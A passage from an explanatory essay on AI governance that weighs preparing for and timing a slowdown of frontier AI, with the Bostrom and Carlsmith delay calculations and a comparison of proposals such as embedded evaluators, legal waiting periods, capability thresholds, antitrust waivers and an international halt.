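A witness made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. The witness said the world can't yet make, verify and enforce agreements to stop advancing frontier AI, and should build that ability so that stopping is an option. This off-switch would not have to shut down all AI development.

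Preparation appeals to people with different views of how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still want a government to be able to respond to one. Preparing doesn't use up a company's lead or create an overhang. It also completes some of the slow steps in advance, so a government could act within weeks in an emergency.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse from the research organisation Forethought, supports an early start for a related reason. They expect AI research to lead, in quick succession, to many consequential decisions about far more than alignment. They argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to future AI systems, because some will come before trustworthy systems exist to help.

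Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company wanted a global agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down. Anthropic's own wording was more cautious. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company as favouring an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models.

The blogger found this hard to take seriously, because a pause would suit a company that would keep earning revenue while its competitors stood still. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier. These suspicions don't show that preparation is a bad idea, but a company that supports having the option to pause gives up nothing until someone uses it.

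Preparation also makes governments more able to slow AI without making them more willing. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs was a modest start, and his successor revoked it on his first day in office. A government with every necessary tool could still refuse to use them for fear of losing ground to China or hurting the stock market. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the trigger for a slowdown into law, so that work on a model that failed a given test could not continue without a new decision to allow it.

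An automatic trigger is also dangerous because officials can abuse the power to stop AI. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting expiry dates on their powers. But powers that expire too soon may not be available when people need them.

### How long should a delay last?

Even with perfect coordination, a delay would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, weighs this loss against the gains in safety, mainly for people alive today. If superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

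A simplified version shows how the argument works. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Let *m* be the chance that a given person dies of something else during that year. The person survives with probability 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) with it. Waiting is better if

*p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *q*).

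The left side is the reduction in risk from waiting, and the right side is the loss from waiting. A high risk alone is therefore not a reason to wait. If the chance of catastrophe is 99% and another year wouldn't lower it, waiting doesn't benefit this person. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom's models generally favour a delay of at most a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

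Carlsmith thinks the case for delay is stronger, partly because he believes Bostrom overestimates the yearly chance of death. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have an average of 40 years left, while Carlsmith uses 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Both figures can be reasonable. Carlsmith's matches the current death rate, but people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so Bostrom's may suit a delay of decades better.

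More importantly, Carlsmith includes future generations. For humanity as a whole, the downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war, destroys its future in the meantime. He puts this chance at about 0.1% a year. He estimates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks developers could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

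The next table applies the formula to a catastrophe risk that starts at 20%. The starting risk and the rates at which it falls are invented for illustration.

| Yearly cost of waiting (*m*) | Best delay if the risk halves each year | Best delay if the risk falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for individuals | 3 years | No delay |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for individuals | 4 years | 10 years |
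| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for humanity | 7 years | 29 years |

Slow progress on safety can justify either no delay or a very long one, depending on how much is lost with each year of delay. The AI Futures Project aims to delay superintelligence to 2040, about 14 years from now. In this example, a delay that long would make sense only if people gave great weight to future generations and safety research was slow but steady.

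By Bostrom's argument, slowing late is better if researchers learn fastest from nearly dangerous models, because a year of delay at that stage removes more risk. But the harm from waiting may change over time. Other AI tools could reduce it by curing diseases, or increase it by helping people make biological weapons. Carlsmith also warns against requiring near-certainty before development resumes, because each further year of waiting carries some risk.

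These calculations assume that governments can start and stop a delay exactly when they choose. If a slowdown takes years to arrange, they have to start arranging it before they know the best time for it. If a slowdown tends to collapse after two years, they should probably not start one while they can learn little from existing models.

### Which pressure would each proposal relieve?

Most current proposals combine preparation with some slowing. They address different obstacles, so a proposal that works well against competition between companies may do nothing about competition between countries.

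| Proposal | Pressure it would mainly relieve | Main pressure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Multipolarity, by letting companies confirm that rivals are careful | Commercial momentum |
| Legal waiting period | Too little time, by slowing recursive self-improvement | Rival states |
| Capability thresholds in law | Commercial momentum, because domestic rivals must meet the same standard | Rival states |
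| OpenAI's evolving limits | Multipolarity, if every leading company joins | Companies that refuse |
| Permission for competitors to coordinate | Multipolarity, by removing a legal risk | Companies that don't want to slow |
| International halt | Rival states and multipolarity | Secret projects and improving methods |

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outsiders called *embedded evaluators*. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. If evaluators at each company could confirm that it was keeping its promises, the others would have less reason to fear cheating. Companies in a stag hunt need that assurance. Evaluators could also save time by gathering evidence while a model was still in training.

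Audits would do less to reassure rivals if companies controlled what the auditors saw. thezvi has a similar worry about compulsory risk reports, which a reluctant company could write to satisfy the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Audits would help only if the auditors could demand changes.

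A legal waiting period is the most direct of Amodei's proposals for slowing recursive self-improvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

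If a new model would double the speed of a company's research, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay that research by 30 to 45 days. The wait would also limit how often AI could help build its own successor, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait or about four with a 90-day wait.

But the rule doesn't limit how much better each successor can be. If every new model doubled the speed of research, research could still become 16 times faster in a year with a 90-day wait, and 64 times faster with a 60-day wait. The agency's power to extend the wait could therefore matter more than the standard length of the wait. Legislators would also have to stop companies from splitting one large improvement into several that are too small to trigger the rule.

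*Capability thresholds* link safety requirements to what a model can do. Under Amodei's plan, officials could stop a company from training or using a model that had reached a threshold without the required safeguards. He also wants risk assessments when a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. These rules would protect careful companies from domestic rivals that skipped precautions, and would apply even to companies that saw no danger. Investors would also have less reason to punish one company for a delay that others might have to accept.

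Some critics want a complete ban on the most powerful AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. In response to the plan, Representative Greg Casar said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." A threshold could work as a ban if nobody could meet the safety standard, so how much the two plans differ depends largely on how strict that standard is and who judges it.

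OpenAI's version of thresholds is *evolving limits*, a cap on how far AI may surpass people that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits a week earlier. Companies would not cross these limits until researchers reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

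Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as the logarithm of perplexity, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

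Perplexity would be difficult to use in a law or agreement. A model's score depends on the text it has to predict, and OpenAI measured its models on its private code. A company can also make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the score from that stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures and develop shared ways of testing. Until companies do that, a rival could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model.

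*Permission for competitors to coordinate* would address a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing protections for joint research would only partly cover an agreement to slow AI.

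In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules.

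Several current and former officials think companies can already work together on safety, but they may not have agreements to slow development in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that government guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those talks reportedly weren't about a broad slowdown.

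A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says the bill has reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. Sharing warnings would help companies judge the danger, but they would still need legal protection to agree to slow down. They would not need it if a law required all of them to slow down, because they could comply without making an agreement.

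*An international halt*, such as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, is the only proposal here that deals directly with rival states. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident that nobody would build AI that could end the world for at least a few years. He is more doubtful about decades, because methods would keep improving in secret. At one estimated rate of progress, if the leading developers paused, a hidden project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

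Restarting development could be as difficult as stopping it. Within one country, a regulator that builds no AI can read a company's safety evidence in confidence and decide whether to let the company continue. But an international body might need staff from both the United States and China, who would have to examine the methods behind each new model. Each government would expect its secrets to leak to the other, and the one in the lead would have more to lose. A treaty that did not allow a restart would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith thinks countries would be less likely to sign it.

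thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei's objections to a pause are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. A halt that included China would answer the first objection but neither of the others.
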